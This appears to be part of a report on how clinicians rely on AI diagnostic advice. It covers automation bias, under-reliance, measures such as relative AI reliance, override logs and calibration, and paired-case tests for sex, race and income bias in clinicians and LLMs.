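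### Whether automation is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this result automation bias. In their view, the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which could have come from any source.

Both groups got their advice from the same LLM, so the comparison measures the effect of the errors, but not the effect of the advice coming from an AI. A physician who read the same false statements in a specialist's letter might have done just as badly. The study also had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than errors harming the second.

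Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already made a comparison close to the missing one in *Do as AI say*. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, which was wrong for two cases. Half of the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record on par with experts in the field.

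Compared with correct advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it about as often.

This supports the objection, and it also counts against the idea that doctors find a machine especially hard to contradict. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, found that clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

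Gaube and colleagues' result is too imprecise to settle whether the label changes the effect of wrong advice. Given their standard errors, the label could change that effect by a factor of two in the odds of a correct diagnosis. They also had no group without advice, so their 40-point difference, like Qazi's 14-point difference, combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

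A better experiment would give physicians the same vignettes with no advice, right advice or wrong advice. Identically worded advice would be attributed to either an LLM or a specialist with the same stated accuracy, and the researchers would record which test results and references each physician opened. If physicians defer more to advice because it comes from an AI, they should check less and make more errors when the wrong advice is attributed to the LLM. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, physicians should make the same errors under both labels. Comparing these results with those of the group without advice would show how many errors the wrong advice caused.

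A study would need roughly 1,570 decisions on wrong advice under each label to detect a five-point difference in accuracy between the labels when accuracy is near 50%. Gaube and colleagues had about 265.

If physicians are too ready to accept any confident diagnosis, and not just one from AI, hospital courses on the weaknesses of LLMs address only part of the problem. Physicians would also need practice in checking colleagues' advice, since wrong advice is equally dangerous to patients whether it is attributed to an AI or a colleague. Even if physicians are equally inclined to follow both, AI advice reaches them differently. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, and can then discuss it, while software may show its answer before they have looked at all.

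### What raises or lowers the risk

Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat. In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, although they still got more than half of those images wrong. The wider evidence is mixed. Jackson and colleagues' review included 11 studies that looked at whether experts act on AI advice less often than novices. Four found that they do, and seven found no clear relationship. Two studies found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. However, clinicians can resist bad advice without recognising that it is bad. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied less on the AI in general, which also means they benefit less when it is right.

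It is less clear that some doctors are gullible by temperament. Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if they always gave the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. This was true of 28% of the radiologists, while another 28% rejected all the wrong advice they saw. But each radiologist saw only two wrong suggestions. If all of them had the same 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by chance. A hospital that used such a short test to identify unreliable doctors would mostly flag people who had been unlucky.

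Time pressure increases reliance on AI, but researchers haven't shown that it makes clinicians accept wrong advice more often. In Rosbach's experiment, experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They moved further towards the AI's estimates on those images, but wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without. The errors were larger with the countdown, by an average of about 8 percentage points of tumour cells, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a crude imitation of the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of specimens still to be read. Relying on AI when rushed can even help. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made physicians without AI less accurate, while those with AI did as well as physicians with no limit. Interruptions and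 more complicated cases made no measurable difference to the students in Lyell's experiment.

Many people worry that an LLM's fluent prose makes its errors more convincing. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The nearest evidence is a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, by Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that an LLM's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady despite the wrong explanations, though they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. The study tested the effect of explanations. To test the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong content in polished and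 in clumsy wording. Other features of wording do have an effect. In one study that Jackson and colleagues review, people agreed more often with advice that told them what to do than with advice that only described the situation.

The largest gap concerns rare errors. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system seldom fails, and then miss its few failures. Research outside medicine supports this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

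If the same holds for clinicians, better AI would make each remaining error more likely to reach a patient while still reducing the total number that do. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept half of its errors, so 150 reach patients. If a better system is wrong in 20 cases and clinicians accept 90% of its errors, 18 reach patients. Both acceptance rates are invented. The experiments described here can't be used to estimate the second because they included planted errors far too often, in 30% of Dratsch's test images, a quarter of Gaube's cases and half of the vignettes for Qazi's second group. The reason is mostly practical, since at an error rate of 1% a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see the 12 wrong suggestions that Dratsch's radiologists saw in 40.

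## Measuring whether clinicians rely on AI at the right times

A clinician can avoid following an AI system's wrong advice by ignoring the system, so avoiding wrong advice isn't enough to show that the clinician uses it well. Rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study often did, is under-reliance. A hospital needs to measure under-reliance alongside automation bias, because training that makes clinicians more suspicious of AI may reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

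### Why acceptance rates are uninformative

The share of the AI's advice that clinicians accept is the easiest figure to collect, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that it is a poor measure of decision quality. Suppose an AI system gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and the clinician accepts seven. Accepting the seven right ones and overriding the rest makes all ten decisions right, while accepting the three wrong ones and four of the right ones makes only four decisions right. The acceptance rate is 70% in both cases. Choosing at random which seven to accept would make 58% of decisions right on average, compared with 70% for accepting everything.

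A high acceptance rate may reflect good judgment of a good system or uncritical acceptance of a poor one, and a low rate is just as ambiguous. An extreme rate can still be informative. If the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, clinicians who accept less than 80% of its advice will be less accurate than the AI alone, because more than half of their overrides must be wrong.

The acceptance rate also counts cases in which the clinician and the AI reached the same answer independently. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, this happened in 740, so a clinician who never looked at the AI's advice would appear to accept 74% of it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a better measure, the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. This excludes cases where the two already agreed, but it counts a switch from right to wrong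 the same as a switch from wrong to right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, covers 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. Twenty of these used novices, so there is little evidence on experts such as clinicians.

### Two rates instead of one

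*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that require three observations per case: the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. The measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, and whatever is missing from 100% is under-reliance. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the clinician holds firm. (A low figure here can reflect reasonable trust as well as automation bias.)

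Neither rate means much without the other. A clinician who switches to the AI's answer at random in 70% of disagreements has a relative AI reliance of 70% and a relative self-reliance of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for any clinician whose switching is unrelated to whether the AI is right, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% roughly measures how well they can tell when to switch.

This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer's own experiment, in which about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which add up to only 101.5%. People switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise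 wrong advice. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 38.9% and left relative self-reliance nearly unchanged, which suggests that people became slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

An overall score can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-medical experiment, people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 66.9% of cases when they saw more detailed advice with explanations, up from 61.8%. They followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Because the AI was right in 75% of cases, following it more often was enough to raise the score. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off, in which explanations that included examples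 raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

Which rate matters more depends on how many cases each covers. In the invented example, the clinician was wrong and the AI right in 180 cases, and the reverse was true in 80. If the AI improves from 100 errors to 20, those numbers become 196 and 16. A clinician who then rejects all wrong advice but accepts only 70% of the corrections leaves about 59 errors uncorrected. One who accepts all advice adds 16 errors. Better AI makes under-reliance the larger source of error, at least if all errors are equally harmful.

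### What physicians did with advice from CORA

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in physicians. Their system, CORA, uses an LLM to answer questions about skin disease and attaches passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, 736 in all. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

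Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts show where the change came from, with the rows for agreement worked out by subtraction:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). Relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). The sum is about 129%, so these physicians were much more discerning than the people judging hotel reviews. (The first row contains a puzzle. In six decisions, physicians seem to have abandoned a right answer that CORA had confirmed, and Chanda and colleagues don't explain why.)

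Although the rates are nearly equal, under-reliance caused more than three times as many errors as over-reliance. Physicians rejected CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 17 times. If they had accepted every CORA answer, they would have been right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%, instead of 608. They settled 64% of disagreements correctly and needed 78% to match CORA. Chanda and colleagues place this result in the region of appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues reserve that term for results that show complementarity, which the physicians did not achieve.

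Citations made a large difference to whether physicians switched:

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer in 77% of disagreements in which it was right and 65% of those in which it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

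Physicians also put too much weight on the absence of a supportive citation. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where they found none, but they kept their own wrong answer in 33 of those 50.

The citations may not have caused all this, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise support. Physicians rated it after seeing CORA's answer. Although the instructions told them to judge the citations independently of whether the answer was correct, those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The counts are also small, and the 35% rests on 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. A proper test would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages merely on the same topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages at all.

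The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from reconsidering alone.

### A before-and-after study in radiography

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also recorded answers before and after advice, but readers can't calculate either reliance rate from the published results. In the study, 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities such as fractures in X-rays of the arm and hand. They first answered from the plain image, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

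When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, and it fell more among students than among qualified radiographers. These are net changes for the whole group, so a 13-point rise could mean that 13 answers in 100 changed from wrong to right, or that 25 did while 12 changed from right to wrong.

The two sets of answers also differ because the first concern single images, while the final ones concern whole examinations of two or more images. Participants may therefore have improved partly because they had seen the other views. Rainey and colleagues asked for another diagnosis after participants had seen every image and heatmap but before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Those answers would have been the best baseline for measuring the effect of the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

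The study illustrates well why trust ratings mislead. Participants rated their trust in AI from 0 to 5, and the average fell by 0.7 in both groups while their overall accuracy with AI improved.

### How a hospital could run its own test

A hospital can use the same kind of past cases as in a test for complementarity, but have each doctor answer twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. For the woman with chest pain, the doctor would read the history, the tracing and the first troponin result. The doctor would then choose whether to discharge her, repeat the blood test or admit her, and give a confidence from 0% to 100%. After seeing the AI's advice as the real product displays it, the doctor would enter a final decision and confidence.

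The software should lock the doctor's first answer and record which results the doctor opens before giving a second. It should show some cases again without AI advice, to measure how often doctors change their minds anyway.

Most of the advice should be the AI's real output, but a good system will make too few errors to measure self-reliance. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, as in the invented example, the clinician is right and the AI wrong in only 16. The hospital therefore also needs seeded-error cases, which are test cases with deliberately wrong advice. The best source is the product's own past mistakes, since invented errors may be much easier or harder to spot than real ones. The set should include both false alarms and false reassurance, but in separate cases so that noticing one doesn't distract clinicians from the other.

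The hospital can then compare the two rates by the doctor's experience, the workload on the shift and patient characteristics such as age or sex. Junior doctors might keep to their own judgment on a quiet afternoon but defer to the AI at night. To test this, the hospital should assign the same mix of cases to both shifts, since night cases may otherwise be harder. It should also choose a few comparisons in advance, because splitting the data makes each estimate less precise. If a hospital split 48 decisions like Chanda's into three equal groups, each group's relative self-reliance would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

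Asking clinicians to record a first answer before they see the AI's advice changes how they rely on it, which is what the hospital wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess. Many products also show the advice before the clinician has formed a view. For these products, the hospital can randomly assign doctors to see each case either with advice from the start or without advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the decisions of groups like these to estimate how often people accepted advice. The estimate applies to the group and can't show which doctors changed their minds.

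Doctors also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. They may look more carefully than usual, especially if they expect planted errors, or less carefully because no patient will be harmed. Chanda's invitations didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. A hospital could also leave this out once, but staff would soon tell each other about the errors.

Frequent errors make this worse. Schemmer and colleagues had an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Doctors who notice so many errors will probably become warier than they are at work, so the test would overstate their self-reliance and understate their acceptance of correct advice. A hospital could keep the error rate at 2% by pooling results across doctors. If 20 doctors each judge 100 cases, they see 40 pieces of wrong advice in total. That is enough for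 a rough departmental figure, but not for assessing individual doctors, who see only two each.

The answer key may also be wrong, because experts may disagree about the correct answer. They are most likely to disagree on cases where the clinician and the AI gave different answers, and only those cases count towards the rates. If the key is wrong in 5 of 48 such cases, the measured rate could be off by about 10 percentage points. A panel that knows neither the clinician's answer nor the AI's should decide the key. The hospital should report the cases on which the panel disagrees separately rather than drop them, because dropping them would make the test easier than real work.

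Planting errors in live care would make the test much less artificial, but it is hard to defend. In the CORA study, physicians who were right at first abandoned their answer after seeing wrong advice in 17 of 48 decisions. At that rate, planting errors in 100 cases that doctors had first judged correctly would cause about 35 wrong decisions, unless something stopped them. Revealing the error before the doctor can sign the order would prevent most of the harm, but a software fault or an interruption at that moment could leave false advice on a patient's record. Planted errors would also give doctors a reason to distrust genuine warnings. A safer compromise is to slip archived cases into the working queue, with staff agreeing to this beforehand and the software removing each case once the doctor has answered. This works for X-rays, which a radiologist can read without meeting the patient, but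 not for the woman in the emergency department.

### What override logs can and cannot show

Hospitals can also measure reliance during ordinary use. Many systems could log the time and reason for each override, which is a clinician's decision to depart from the AI's advice. If the hospital later learns which decisions were right, it can use formulas from Schoeffer and colleagues for yes-or-no decisions to calculate how often clinicians accept or override correct and incorrect advice. The formulas need three totals: the acceptance rate (*A*), the AI system's accuracy (*S*) and the accuracy of the final decisions (*F*). For example, the share of all cases in which the clinician accepts correct advice is (*A* + *S* + *F* − 100%) / 2.

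Suppose that in 1,000 cases clinicians accept 94% of the AI's advice, the AI is right in 90% and the final decision is right in 92%. Clinicians then accept correct advice in 880 cases and incorrect advice in 60. They override the AI correctly in 40 cases and wrongly in 20. From the log alone, a reviewer could count the 60 overrides but couldn't tell that 20 of them were mistakes.

Even the full account isn't enough to calculate the two reliance rates, because the log doesn't record what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's advice. Among the 60 cases where clinicians accepted an AI error, some would have made the same mistake unaided, while others gave up a right answer. The clinician's decision can also prevent evidence from being collected. If a doctor overrides "likely heart attack" and sends the patient home without a second troponin test, the hospital may never learn that the AI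 was right.

Logs are least useful for studying missed warnings. When a background checker fails to warn about a dangerous order, the clinician has nothing to override, so the log has no entry. Clicks are also a poor record of behaviour, since a doctor can accept a suggestion just to close the window and then not act on it, or dismiss a warning after already dealing with the problem.

Logs are useful for detecting changes. If overrides of one type of alert double in the week after a software update, the hospital has a good reason to review those cases, even if the overall override rate is hard to interpret.

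### Checking confidence against correctness

When a clinician and an AI disagree, it matters how confident each is and whether that confidence is justified. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A hospital can check this by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of answers in each group that were right. If a doctor gives 100 answers at about 90% confidence and 75 are right, the doctor is overconfident. Even with 100 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so most doctors would need a long series of cases for a useful comparison.

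The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A doctor who is 90% sure adds 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Lower scores are better, but they reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so the grouped comparison is still necessary. Schemmer's participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. Those ratings can show whether surer answers were more often right, but not whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, because "5 out of 7" is not a probability.

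The AI's confidence needs the same check on the hospital's own patients. In Rainey's study, the AI missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence. One such miss is little evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated system would still be wrong about once in 143 answers at that level. But the AI was right on only 57% of the examinations, so its average confidence would have to be about 57% for it to be calibrated. In the four examples illustrated in the study, two right and two wrong, the average was 86%. Four examples are too few to establish that the AI was overconfident, but a radiographer who took those percentages literally would have had little reason to look again.

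Physicians' confidence also gives some information about cases that neither reliance rate covers. In the CORA study, the physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 decisions, and physicians corrected none of them. If physicians at a hospital become more confident in such answers after seeing the AI agree, the AI is making those errors harder to catch, even though no decision has changed.

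## Implicit bias in clinicians and in AI systems, and how to test for it

A hospital can know how often its clinicians and AI systems make mistakes without knowing which patients suffer them. If both miss heart attacks mainly in women, the average error rate may look acceptable while women get worse care than men.

### What counts as implicit bias

Implicit bias is a systematic difference in judgment between patient groups that is neither stated nor intended. A doctor who wants to treat everyone alike may still order fewer tests for women than for men with the same symptoms. In an AI system, implicit bias is a difference that nobody specified, such as a model recommending an operation less often for poor patients. A written rule that denies the operation to everyone over 80 may also be unfair, but anyone can read it and object, whereas finding an implicit bias requires comparing the model's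 decisions across patient groups.

Open prejudice is easier to detect because some people admit to it. *The Perpetual Cycle of Racial Bias in Healthcare and Healthcare Education* reviews a Canadian study in which 8.3% of physicians reported unfavourable feelings towards Indigenous people and 25% said they preferred White people.

Cognitive biases are errors in reasoning that can affect any patient. One is premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives, as when a doctor decides that chest pain is acid reflux and asks nothing more. A doctor who does this has a cognitive bias, and also has an implicit bias if it happens more often with women than with men.

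Pressure probably makes clinicians more prone to implicit bias. *Addressing implicit bias in pharmacy* argues that people under pressure rely more on mental shortcuts, which stereotypes often shape. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) reviews an experiment that fits this account. Physicians judged a vignette after seeing words related to race too briefly to notice them. Words associated with Black or Hispanic people led to less serious diagnoses, but only under high time pressure. This is weak evidence, because the experiment had 81 participants and only 2% of the physicians invited took part.

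### When a patient's sex should matter

Some differences in treatment are medically justified, but a difference in risk does not always justify a difference in treatment. Suppose that 10% of men and 5% of women who arrive with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack. A doctor is then correct to start with a lower estimate for a woman. But a second troponin test is cheap and safe, and it might be worth doing whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1%. If so, both men and women with this pain should get the test, and a doctor who orders it only for men is treating women differently without a medical reason.

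For a riskier procedure, such as threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, the threshold might be 8%. The average man would then qualify but the average woman would not, which is fair if the figures are right. Her symptoms can reverse this. In the earlier example, sweating together with arm pain was eight times as common in patients having a heart attack as in others. The chance that a woman with both symptoms is having a heart attack is about 30%, well above the chance for a man whose only known symptom is chest pain.

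The figures may themselves result from bias. If doctors miss a third of women's heart attacks and nobody discovers the mistakes, the records will show a rate of 5% when the true rate is 7.5%. A doctor or an AI system that learns from those records will order too few tests for women and so miss some of their heart attacks.

Doctors do not seem to be simply following the statistics when they judge men and women differently. In one study that FitzGerald and Hurst review, 256 American physicians judged filmed patients with signs of coronary heart disease and estimated how common the disease is in men and women. For 48% of them, the judgments and estimates were inconsistent. The physicians were less certain of the diagnosis in women, and their estimates did not explain why.

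### What clinicians associate and what they do

The most widely used measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures. In one version, a doctor presses one key for White faces and pleasant words, and another for Black faces and unpleasant words. The pairings then switch, so Black faces share a key with pleasant words. A doctor who sorts faster with the first pairing scores as having an implicit preference for White people. Other versions test stereotypes, for example by replacing the pleasant words with words about following medical advice.

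FitzGerald and Hurst found 42 articles on implicit bias in physicians and nurses, published between March 2003 and March 2013. Fifteen used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), two used briefly shown words or faces, and 25 used vignettes. Evidence of bias appeared in 35 of the 42, at about the level found in the general population. The count somewhat overstates the evidence because eight of the articles seem to analyse data from the same study and two more share another dataset, leaving at most 34 separate datasets. Journals may also have been less likely to publish studies that found no bias.

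Researchers disagree about whether a doctor's IAT score predicts how that doctor treats patients. FitzGerald and Hurst count four studies in which higher scores were associated with vignette decisions that favoured White patients, but two of these used the same 86 paediatricians, and FitzGerald and Hurst's table lists a third as a study of bias about mental illness. They also cite a study of medical students and three later studies of clinical decisions that found no link, including one on real treatment for high blood pressure. They conclude that good evidence of a direct effect on treatment is lacking. The evidence on communication is better. In three studies of real visits, Black patients rated their interactions with physicians lower when the physicians had higher bias scores.

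The lack of correlation between IAT scores and treatment doesn't show that doctors treat everyone alike. If every doctor in a hospital undertreated Black patients by the same amount, the correlation would be zero because there would be no differences between doctors to predict. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors treat patients equally should measure the treatment they give, and it has no good grounds for using the IAT to clear or accuse individual doctors.

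Vignette experiments measure bias in decisions by giving doctors the same case with one attribute of the patient changed. In an Anglo-American experiment, 256 primary care doctors asked middle-aged women with symptoms of heart disease the fewest questions and prescribed them the least heart medication. Of the 25 vignette articles, 20 reported at least one bias, but a study that compares ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. A study of 2,872 emergency physicians found that ethnicity had no effect on opioid prescriptions, but each physician saw three patients of different ethnicities and may well have guessed the study's purpose.

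Audits of records and other studies of real care avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients in which men and women had similar pain scores, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women got an opioid. The women also waited longer. However, the men and women may have had different illnesses or asked for different things, and researchers can adjust only for what staff wrote down. The gap also doesn't show which group got the right care, since some of the men may have received opioids they did not need.

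### How an AI system becomes biased

Developers can introduce bias by training a system to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that American health systems relied on to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. But less money is spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

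Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because that patient struggles to get appointments. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second patient as less needy, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

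Unrepresentative training data can also cause bias. Healthy women tend to have lower troponin levels than healthy men. If nine in ten patients in the training data are men and the system learns a single cut-off, the one with the fewest errors overall will be close to the best cut-off for men and too high to detect some heart attacks in women. Deleting the patient's sex from the data would not help, because the error comes from using the same cut-off for both sexes.

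LLMs also learn associations between groups of people and illnesses, habits or character from the text they train on. Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient cases. Newer models still have such associations. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-5 picked the face the researchers expected in 94% of 600 judgments of competence, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. None of this work involved patients, so it can't show whether the associations affect treatment.

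### LLM recommendations and patients' labels

A paired-case test presents the same case with only one patient attribute changed and compares the decisions. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes such a test, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. TechTarget reports that half of the cases came from real patients and that one version of each case, the control, had no social label.

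All nine models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (sexual and gender minorities) more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

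More care isn't necessarily better care. If a procedure is unnecessary for a patient without a label, recommending it for an otherwise identical patient with one is an error of commission. Some labels carry medical information. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover and no easy way to return for a check-up. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why income should affect who needs a scan.

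*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, so the recommendation can't have depended on what was wrong with the patient. GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested 12 LLMs on 100 invented cases and repeated every combination of model, case and label ten times. Labels again changed the recommendations, but partly in the opposite direction. The models recommended mental health referral less often for homeless patients (by 7.7 percentage points) and Black transgender women (by 12.2 points) than for patients without a label. They recommended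 brain scans slightly more often for low-income patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a bias found in one task will have the same direction in another.

Young and Matthews tested AI models on pain treatment in November 2026 and found almost no differences by patient race or sex. They gave 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own. Each case was varied by stating the patient's race and sex or implying them through a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale.

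Their results on opioids are less reassuring, because the data could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points for every model and group. The panel also did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model, the same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

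These findings don't contradict Omar's, since Young and Matthews did not test income, homelessness or sexual orientation, or ask about mental health. They also don't show that all LLMs are free of bias in pain treatment. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese LLMs, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Running a paired-case test

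A hospital that wants to know whether an LLM treats men and women with chest pain alike should test it on a decision that the patient's sex ought not to affect, such as whether to repeat the troponin test. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) likewise uses vignettes that clinicians wrote so that the first diagnostic steps are the same for both sexes.

The case should also leave room for judgment. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so no bias could appear. Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. A test that uses only textbook cases could therefore miss a model's bias.

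The hospital then writes two versions that differ only in the patient's sex and the words that go with it. If it uses names to imply sex or race, it needs several names for each group. In Young and Matthews' study, one model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If the study had used only Greg Baker's name for White men, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of one name for a bias against the whole group.

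An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the hospital submits each version many times, with the same instructions and settings its clinicians use. It measures bias as the difference between the two recommendation rates. If the LLM recommends a second troponin test in 180 of 200 runs for the man (90%) and 164 of 200 for the woman (82%), the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15.

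Some studies instead report how often the answer changed, which is easy to misread. An LLM that recommends a test in 90% of runs will give different answers in 18% of pairs of runs on the same case (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In the example, the man's and the woman's answers would differ in about 24% of pairs. Most of that is ordinary variation, so reporting that 24% of recommendations changed would make the bias look three times as large as it is.

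The same caution applies to *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of dental X-ray assessments. When the researchers added demographic cues, the diagnosis changed in 7.4% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are evidence of bias only to the extent that they exceed the rate at which each model changes its diagnosis when given the same input again. Young and Matthews measured that rate for their models and found that changing the patient's identity typically altered the answer only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

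If the hospital repeats one case many times, it still learns only about that case. It needs dozens of cases, and should calculate the difference for each one before averaging the differences. With only six cases, there is a 3% probability that all six would differ in the same direction by chance, which is too high if the hospital is comparing several patient groups.

Clinicians need a different design because a doctor who sees both versions will probably recognise the case and give the same answer twice. The hospital has to assign each doctor to one version at random and compare the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 82%, it would need about 290 doctors per version if each judged a single case. Giving each doctor many different cases reduces that number but makes the purpose easier to guess. Either way, the result describes the doctors as a group and can't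 show that a particular doctor is biased.

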